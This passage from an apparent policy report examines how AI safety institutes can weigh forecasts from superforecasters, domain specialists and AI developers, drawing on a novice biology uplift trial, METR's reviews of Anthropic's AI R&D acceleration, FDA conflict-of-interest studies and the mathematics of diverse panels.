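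Read literally, the specialists' answers implied that the risk for 2028 was now five times as high. But later in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a differently composed panel of 77 specialists and superforecasters nearly the same question, and the median was again 0.3%. If anything, it should have been higher, because the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels may have had different views, or people may be poor at predicting how much a test result will change their minds. If the second explanation is right, an institute should ask them again once the result is in.

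In the 2025 study, the median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Nobody can score these answers yet, because the situation they describe has not arisen.

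### Forecasting what novices can do with AI

Fixing an experiment on paper is easier than fixing it in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with the practical work. In summer 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks, with equipment but hardly any instructions. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

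The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a relatively harmless virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did so.

The panel of 77 (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) made forecasts of these results before they came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The table compares them with the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

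| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small and their members disagreed widely, so these results don't establish that superforecasters understand laboratory work better than virologists do. For success with AI, the difference between virologists and everyone else narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.065), and the difference between superforecasters and all the specialists was not close to it (p = 0.239). Parry and colleagues redrew the sample many times at random, and over 75% of the redrawn samples had the same order, with the superforecasters lowest and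 the virologists highest. The order is probably right, but it comes from a single trial.

The virologists' largest error was in their forecast for novices without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the actual rate. Between the two columns, their median forecast rises by 10 percentage points and the superforecasters' by 8. The difference between two medians may not equal the uplift a typical member expected from AI, but these figures provide little evidence that the groups disagreed much about that uplift, which misuse thresholds usually depend on.

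#### How much the trial can settle

There were only nine successes in total, and the four in 77 with AI are consistent with a true success rate of about 1% to 13%. The superforecasters' estimate of 16% was therefore somewhat too high, and the virologists' 40% was far too high.

The trial is much less informative about uplift. Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate, so the data are compatible with the doubling that the superforecasters' medians imply. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

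Some results suggested that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In growing cells, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

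The trial team had expected growing cells to be hard, because people normally learn it by working beside someone experienced, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than consultations with experts had suggested, and the AI models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. An institute should therefore run laboratory tests, where it safely can, to check specialists' beliefs about which step holds attackers back.

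A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), argues that it may underestimate what people could do with the same models outside a trial. Participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped them see what was going wrong. The trial also covered only novices doing standard procedures, not experts attempting something new. On computer-based biology tasks, by contrast, Scale Labs found that novices with AI consistently did better than novices with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several tests.

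The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since. After seeing the result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Such panels have often underestimated AI progress, so these forecasts look like an overcorrection, although someone would have to repeat the trial to show it.

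Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, by contrast, gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, but OpenAI did raise it. A model could qualify as high risk by giving people with basic training "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating such a threat. Forecasters therefore overestimated AI's help to novices when scientists counted who finished the work, but underestimated it when a developer judged whether the help was "meaningful".

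### Why neither group is reliably better

Superforecasters have tended to expect less change than specialists. In 2022 they thought high AI test scores were less likely, and they predicted more expensive hydrogen and less captured carbon dioxide. In 2025 they predicted that fewer novices would succeed in the laboratory. This tendency made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology and laboratory work, where less happened than people expected, but less accurate on AI tests, where progress exceeded expectations.

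How superforecasters rank against specialists depends heavily on the choice of questions. Scoring mostly AI test results would favour the specialists, while scoring mostly practical results might favour the superforecasters. An institute that picked the group with the better total score could end up selecting for a general expectation of fast or slow change rather than for knowledge of the particular risk.

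The tendency may also be weakening. In spring 2026 the median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts. A rule based on the 2022 tournament that adjusts superforecasters' answers upwards might already be out of date.

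Errors in opposite directions can cancel out and go unnoticed. Suppose a panel underestimates how soon AI will match virologists on a test, but overestimates how much novices could do with a model that did. The first error lowers its estimate of the risk and the second raises it, so the total could be about right by luck. Nobody would notice either mistake until a model passed the test years earlier than the panel expected and the developer had no safeguards ready.

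#### Near-term accuracy and long-term risk

The people who were most accurate about the next few years do not seem to agree about the chance of disaster. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters about long-run threats to humanity, especially from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did little to change either side's mind, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. When the first 38 questions resolved, the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero.

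Two of the later studies fit this result. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. That gap is small given that the middle half of the panel's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. These findings make it harder to justify weighting people's risk estimates by their scores on short-run questions.

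### Whether reputation is a better guide

If the choice of group does not settle whom to trust, an institute might look for the best individuals, most obviously by reputation. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether reputation identifies them. In 2010 the researchers ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and the control of animal and plant diseases. Participants briefly introduced themselves, then rated how well they and everyone else would answer questions about their field. They answered five to ten questions whose answers the researchers could check, discussed the group's estimates, and answered again in private.

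The specialists agreed closely about who was good. Their self-ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings, even though some had only just met and had spoken for about a minute each. Those with more years of experience generally got higher ratings.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged across the workshops from −0.39 to 0.22 in the first round and from −0.47 to 0.12 in the second. A negative correlation means that higher-rated people were more accurate. No single correlation was statistically significant, but with 13 to 25 people in each workshop, only a strong one would have been. Five of the six second-round correlations were negative, so reputation may help predict accuracy, but far too weakly to justify letting the most eminent person set the number.

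After discussion, the group's average was about as accurate as the highest-rated person's original answers, or more accurate, although that person did slightly better in one workshop. Discussion also improved average accuracy in all six workshops, whereas in the 2022 tournament it hardly changed anyone's views on long-run risk. This is probably because Burgman's participants could clarify what a question meant and share relevant facts, while no fact available in 2022 could settle the chance of a catastrophe decades later.

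Each workshop had at least one person who was consistently quite accurate, but their peers' ratings did not identify them. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find such people is to test them on questions like those they will have to answer for the real decision.

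## How to use developers' judgments when they have a stake

Many of the people who can best answer test questions about a frontier model work for the company that built it. A safety institute needs their knowledge, but that does not by itself justify giving them a vote on where the threshold goes or whether their own model has crossed it.

### What developers know and what they stand to gain

Developers see their models long before anyone else does, and some models they never release. Seeing these models can change the answer to a factual question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably think that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The data show a lasting acceleration once the unreleased models are included.

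Outside evaluators also depend on what developers tell them. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Developers also know how their safeguards fail, because they run the filters and read the logs.

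One argument against giving developers a vote is that they have money at stake. A crossed threshold can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release, and rivals may not be delaying theirs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus for selling shares to the public, presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and warns that the company will lose to rivals without such AI. Staff may also own shares, be loyal to colleagues, or think well of safeguards they built. The policy experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues ranked conflicts of interest among their greatest concerns.

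These interests don't all bias estimates in the same direction. A company about to sell shares might want investors to think its research is speeding up, but regulators to think nothing dangerous has happened yet. An institute therefore can't remove the bias by applying a standard correction to a developer's estimates.

### What Anthropic's staff surveys asked

Anthropic has used its own employees' opinions to help decide whether a model had crossed a threshold for AI research. It reported the results in system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and how it was tested.

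In November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Claude Opus 4.5, most of them heavy users of the company's coding tool. None thought the model could completely automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job. The median respondent reported being about twice as productive with the model, and the mean answer was over three times. Commenters in a LessWrong thread by wunan suspected these figures were inflated.

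The early 2026 survey for Claude Opus 4.6 mattered more. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. METR obtained the questions and criticised them in detail in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)."

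Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. The two panels in the earlier example would act at 10% and at 1%, so neither could have used even a unanimous answer of "under 50%" to decide whether to act.

Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question and Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR expected the company to correct this.

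METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. The design was still a problem, because the company asked only the worried people to reconsider, which could only make the count more reassuring. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, but nobody followed up with them.

The survey's wording also suggested which answer was expected. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" a stricter safety level, and the table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option for less than 1% or a free choice of percentage. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report,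 including its own tests and months of public use. METR wrote in its summary of the review that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on interviews with the people involved when it attributed a jump in capability to human research. It conceded that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

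#### What employees can and can't tell an institute

Employees are good sources of specific details, such as the mistakes a model makes, the tasks they have stopped doing by hand and the work they still don't trust it with. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. An outsider would struggle to learn this from a benchmark.

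Developers are poor at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to doubt what people report about their own speed.

Even if staff accurately report how much faster AI makes them, their reports don't settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in October 2026 Anthropic staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR, which treated the polls as very loose evidence, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both estimates could be right.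 Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which staff spend 55 working and 45 waiting for training runs. If AI makes the staff work 12 times faster, their work takes about 5 days and the project takes about 50, so the pace only doubles.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth of improvement at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The company can "observe or expect" the doubling. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated the threshold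 since its previous report, shortly before applying it to itself.

#### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

In that report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, was less definite. The central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

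In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

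Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. But the organisations disagreed about how to describe a near miss, and the company's wording mattered a good deal. A reader told "less than two" might imagine 1.3. An institute with a cut-off of 10% might have acted if it had known about the word "plausible" in the private report.

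#### November: METR's wider assessment

METR released a second document the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The METR staff who worked on it, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Most of the METR staff concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

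Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also notes. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share.

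Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster than it was. The gains might also be smaller on messy work that is hard to grade. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not present the judgment as METR's, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra was judging where the company stood in autumn, so this is compatible with the majority view about July.

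#### 10 November: a threshold met by expectation

Anthropic changed its position over successive versions of its prospectus. On 26 October it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

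There is a good argument for counting expected progress, because by the time benchmark scores show that research has sped up, the research is already done, and safeguards triggered by the scores will arrive late. But expected progress is a forecast, and in this case the forecasters worked for the company. The same rule that let Anthropic act early would let a less cautious developer avoid acting by forecasting slower progress.

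Anthropic's judgment is also hard to check, because outsiders know least about the evidence on which the decision depends. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen internal forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions.

#### What the redactions cost

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, gave the same reason and added that the details were commercially sensitive, but he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also agreed with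 many of METR's conclusions.

This is a serious argument, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could increase the risk that the threshold exists to control. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would also make this argument, and readers can't tell the two motives apart. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". But the argument does not apply to a government institute that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the evidence.

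### How financial ties affect expert votes

Nobody has measured how a stake in an AI company changes someone's judgment of a threshold. The nearest thing to a long record of how financial ties relate to expert votes comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where advisory committee members vote on drugs and disclose their ties.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members stood aside. When the researchers excluded voters with conflicts from the counts at 76 meetings about particular drugs, most of the margins became less favourable to the drug, but no result changed.

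Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, compared different kinds of financial tie using votes by nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. A member with no ties had about a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, the drug's maker. The chance was 63% for a member with ties only to the sponsor, and 84% for one who had served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no bias in the sponsor's favour.

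Neither study shows that money changed anyone's mind. Companies may recruit advisers who already like their products, and nobody knows what the correct votes were. But the cause hardly matters when choosing panel members, since the votes lean the same way in either case. A developer's employee is most like a member with an exclusive tie, but also has a salary and perhaps shares. A virologist who has advised three rival AI companies is less worrying than one who has advised only the company whose model is under review.

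Lurie's finding that no result changed is only partly reassuring. If two members of a twelve-person committee each become 11 percentage points more likely to vote for a drug, the drug gains an average of 0.22 votes, which will rarely change the result. The same bias would change results more often on a panel where half the members were AI developers.

Studies of energy costs suggest a milder problem. *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions on experts' estimates of the future costs of photovoltaics* (Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, 2015) combined five studies in which 65 experts estimated the future cost of solar power. Central estimates did not differ between experts in industry, academia and government, although they had differed in earlier work on nuclear power. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence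 in Their Judgments About Future Energy Technologies* (Nemet, Anadón and Verdolini, 2017) compared 169 experts on five technologies and found that those from the private sector were generally more confident, meaning that they gave narrower ranges. These experts were not deciding whether their own employer could release a product, so they were under less pressure. Still, the results suggest that an institute should look at the width of developers' ranges as well as their central estimates.

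### Comparing the remedies

**Disclosure** takes little effort, and no other remedy works well without it. But it does little by itself, since the FDA's conflicted members had disclosed their ties and voted anyway. It should list exclusive ties separately and also cover shares and recent job offers. METR set a useful example by disclosing that one member of its team had received and declined an offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked their work.

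**Recusal**, in which a person with a conflict of interest takes no part, suits an outside specialist whom the institute can replace. Excluding every conflicted voter from the drug committees would not have changed any result. If developers were recused, however, the panel would lose the unreleased models and internal results it most needs.

**Letting developers testify but not vote** gives the panel access to their knowledge. At FDA advisory committee meetings, drug companies present their data and answer questions but don't vote. An AI developer could submit test results, explain how its safeguards work and challenge errors in the panel's reasoning. It would still influence the outcome by choosing what to present, so the panel needs the right to ask for data the developer didn't offer.

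**Scoring developers on the same seed questions as everyone else** would expose general overconfidence. Seed questions are ones whose answers the institute knows or will soon know. Developers could also give the institute sealed forecasts of their next model's results before training finishes. A good score would not prove that someone is unbiased, because a person can answer harmless questions honestly and still slant their answer to the one that would delay a release. Developers may also have seen the answers, or be able to influence them. Scores should therefore affect how seriously the institute takes a developer's factual estimates, but a good score is not a reason to give the developer a vote.

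**Embedded assessors** are outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They can check what a witness left out, provided the company can't suppress their findings. METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show how much the terms of access and publication can vary.

| METR's work | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|
| Review of the February risk report (May) | Redact or veto; made no redactions |
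| Summary of tests on Mythos 5.1 (September) | Review and edit, with METR approving the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section of the August report (October) | Redact or veto; made no redactions |
| Assessment of AI research (November) | Redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on a document alone. That month Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access like an employee's. Anthropic said it could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them.

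Assessors with these rights still depend on the company. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but developers give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. It admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the November project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion and could not require Anthropic to continue the check.

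Companies could build some independence internally, but few have documented doing so. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve developers a zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score on having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

A safety institute should therefore take evidence from developers, score their factual estimates, and give votes only to people without exclusive ties to the company under review. It should also have assessors inside the company whose access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, which in practice requires a legal right or a binding contract. The assessors should show the institute the unredacted evidence even when they can't publish it. If a government institute had held METR's position in August, it could have read "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2" three months before the public learned how close the question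 was.

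## When a more varied panel is more accurate

After excluding people with exclusive ties to the company under review, an institute still has to choose its panel. Domain specialists and forecasters have both made large errors about AI, and neither group has been reliably better, so the natural choice is to invite some of each. Adding people from a different group makes the panel more accurate if their mistakes differ from those of the existing members, but hardly helps if they make the same mistakes.

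### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose several people estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Person i gives the estimate sᵢ, and c is the average of all the estimates. Each person's error is the gap between that person and the average, plus the gap between the average and the truth:

sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squared gaps plus twice their product. Averaging over everyone removes the product, because people's deviations from their own average always sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

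(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the average therefore equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. It holds for any set of numbers. Romaniega points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) that it is a form of Pythagoras' theorem. The table applies it to three panels when the true value is 5.

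| Estimates | Average | Members' mean squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 13 | 7 | 24.67 | 20.67 | 4 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 12 | 59.67 | 10.67 | 49 |
| 2, 6, 19 | 9 | 68.67 | 52.67 | 16 |

Variance is never negative, so the squared error of the panel's average can't exceed the mean squared error of its members. The average can still be less accurate than the best member, as on the first panel, where the person who answered 6 was closer than the average of 7. But an institute seldom knows in advance who the best member will be, and reputation is a poor way to find out.

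The third panel is the same as the first, except that one answer is 19 instead of 13. Its variance is more than twice as large, but its average is twice as far from the truth. Changing one person's estimate changes both terms on the right of the equation, so a larger variance need not mean a smaller error. The third panel is a counterexample to what Page argued in a lecture that Romaniega quotes, that a crowd goes badly wrong only when its members are both alike and mistaken. Elsewhere Page correctly advised against simply picking the most varied group, because the mean squared error of a group's members is always at least as large as the variance of their estimates.

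Before the truth is known, an institute can calculate only the variance of the estimates. A wide spread could come from people who each know a different part of the answer, or from people who are guessing.

### Errors on both sides of the truth

The first panel has estimates both above and below 5. Its members miss by 4 on average, but the panel's average misses by only 2. The second panel's estimates are all too high. Its members miss by 3, 7 and 11, an average of 7, and the panel's average also misses by 7, so averaging does not reduce the error as measured by plain distance from the truth.

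In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) use "bracketing" to describe two estimates that fall on opposite sides of the truth. When that happens, the error of the averaged estimate must be smaller than the two judges' average error, even when error is measured as simple distance from the truth. They also found in experiments that people often wrongly believe an average of two estimates is only as accurate as the typical judge. A panel chair who believed this would see little reason to average, and might adopt the view of whoever seemed most expert.

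The main reason to mix groups is bracketing, where some estimates fall above the true value and others below it. Colleagues with the same training are likely to err in the same direction, while someone from another field may err in the other. But groups can disagree without bracketing the true value. Superforecasters and virologists gave quite different forecasts for novices using AI in the laboratory, but both were too high, so no average of the two could have been right.

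### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) treat an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias towards guessing too high or too low. Averaging more people's estimates shrinks the random error but not a bias they all share. Experts who rely on the same information can also make the same mistake on one question without having any general bias. For example, if every virologist on a panel has read the same flawed experiment, a tenth opinion adds little to the first nine. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how to combine opinions that depend on each other in this way.

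Error correlation measures this overlap. At 0, knowing that one member guessed too high is no help in predicting whether another did. At 1, equally accurate members all make the same error. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that each further source can add very little. For n equally accurate experts, each pair of whom has an error correlation of r, the equivalent number is

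n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9, independent experts. More experts of the same kind can never raise that number above 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2.

If the panel draws on several groups, the sum of one member's correlations with all the others replaces (n − 1) × r. For example, a panel might have four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between groups. Each member has four others in the same group and fifteen in other groups, so the panel is equivalent to 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.1), or about 4.4, independent experts. The table compares other panels with the same correlations.

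| Panel | Equivalent number of independent experts |
|---|---|
| 20 people from one group | 1.9 |
| 1,000 people from one group | 2.0 |
| 4 people, one from each of four groups | 3.1 |
| 8 people, two from each of four groups | 3.8 |
| 20 people, five from each of four groups | 4.4 |
| 1,000 people, 250 from each of four groups | 5.0 |

The average of four experts from different groups is therefore more accurate than the average of a thousand from the same group. If a single expert is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of twenty from one group is off by 7.2, and the average of twenty split evenly across four groups is off by 4.7. The average of twenty fully independent experts would be off by 2.2.

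These correlations are only illustrative, and the benefit of mixing depends heavily on the correlation between groups. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the four groups of five would be worth only 2.2 independent experts, hardly better than a single group. The higher correlation may be closer to the truth for forecasts of AI test scores, which specialists and superforecasters have both tended to underestimate.

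An institute can estimate the correlations from seed questions by recording how far above or below the true answer each person was. It needs a fair number of questions, because with only ten, an observed correlation of 0.5 between two people is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.86. Averaging over many pairs gives a steadier figure.

### When a less accurate group helps

So far we have assumed that all the experts are equally accurate. In practice, an institute may have one accurate group and be considering adding another that is less accurate but makes different mistakes.

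Suppose both groups are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over many questions. Let the first group's typical error be 1 and the second's k, where "typical" means the square root of the mean squared error. If r is the correlation between their errors, an equal average of the two has a mean squared error of (1 + k² + 2rk) / 4. This is smaller than the first group's own when

k < √(r² + 3) − r

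If the two groups' errors are uncorrelated, adding the second group improves the average when its typical error is less than 1.73 times the first group's. This limit falls to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.05 at 0.9, where the second group has to be nearly as accurate as the first.

For example, suppose specialists' estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points and a second group's by 15. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average of the two is typically off by 9.0 points, slightly better than the specialists alone. If the correlation is 0.5, the average is off by 10.9 points, and the institute would do better to use only the specialists.

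An institute could give the second group less weight instead of leaving it out. With the right weight, the group helps a little whenever k is less than 1/r. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the second group is one seventh, which reduces the typical error from 10 points to 9.8. That small gain could easily disappear if the institute had misjudged the correlation, and it might not justify the cost of recruiting the group.

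The public did so badly in the 2022 forecasting tournament that they would probably fail this test on most factual questions. Including them for legitimacy is a separate matter, because the aim is not a more accurate estimate.

### Whether diversity can matter more than ability

Page is better known for a stronger claim, made with the economist Lu Hong. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 job applicants and can hire either the twenty with the best scores or twenty at random. They give conditions under which the random team does better, and sum up the result as "diversity trumps ability". Many people have since cited it to argue for diversity, including in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

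Their model is about searching for a solution. Each possible solution, such as the design of an engine, has a value, such as its efficiency. A problem solver starts somewhere, looks for improvements by a personal method, and stops when that method finds no more. In a group, the next person starts where the last one got stuck, and the group stops only when everybody is stuck at the same solution. Hong and Page assume that:

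- no solver ever makes a solution worse;
- no solver finds the best solution from every starting point;
- at every solution except the best one, at least one solver can move to another;
- a single solver has the best average performance.

The theorem assumes that solvers are drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. It states that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random do better than the best N₁ out of N drawn at random. In the proof, a large enough random group reaches the best solution because, wherever one member gets stuck, another can make progress. If N is also much larger than N₁, the best N₁ solvers are all copies of the single best one, who sometimes gets stuck.

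Hong and Page also ran simulations. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step sizes between 1 and 12, tried them in order, and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. Over 50 trials, the ten best solvers working as a group reached an average value of 92.56, and a group of ten random solvers reached 94.53. The random solvers were individually almost as good as the best ones. In one run, the best solver in the whole pool scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. Candidates for a real panel can differ much more in ability.

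#### Thompson's critique and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticizes both the theorem and the simulations. She illustrates the theorem with six solvers, picked by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand rolls will include the best solver well over fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of that solver, who by assumption do no better together than one alone. The theorem thus compares all the solvers, including the best, with the best solver alone. Employers can't hire copies of one applicant, and fifty real people with similar skills would divide up the work.

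Thompson also found that the theorem was false as first stated, because it fails if two solutions have the same value. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, dismissed Thompson's criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, except for the point about randomness discussed below, and argued that a simple tie-breaking rule would repair the theorem. Romaniega disagrees, with the stronger argument. If four solutions are worth 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1, solvers who only ever move between the two middle ones satisfy the assumption that somebody can always move, but they never reach the best. A tie-breaking rule would only make them settle on one of the middle solutions. The theorem does hold if we assume that somebody can always find a strictly better solution, but its conclusion is then little more than a restatement of that assumption.

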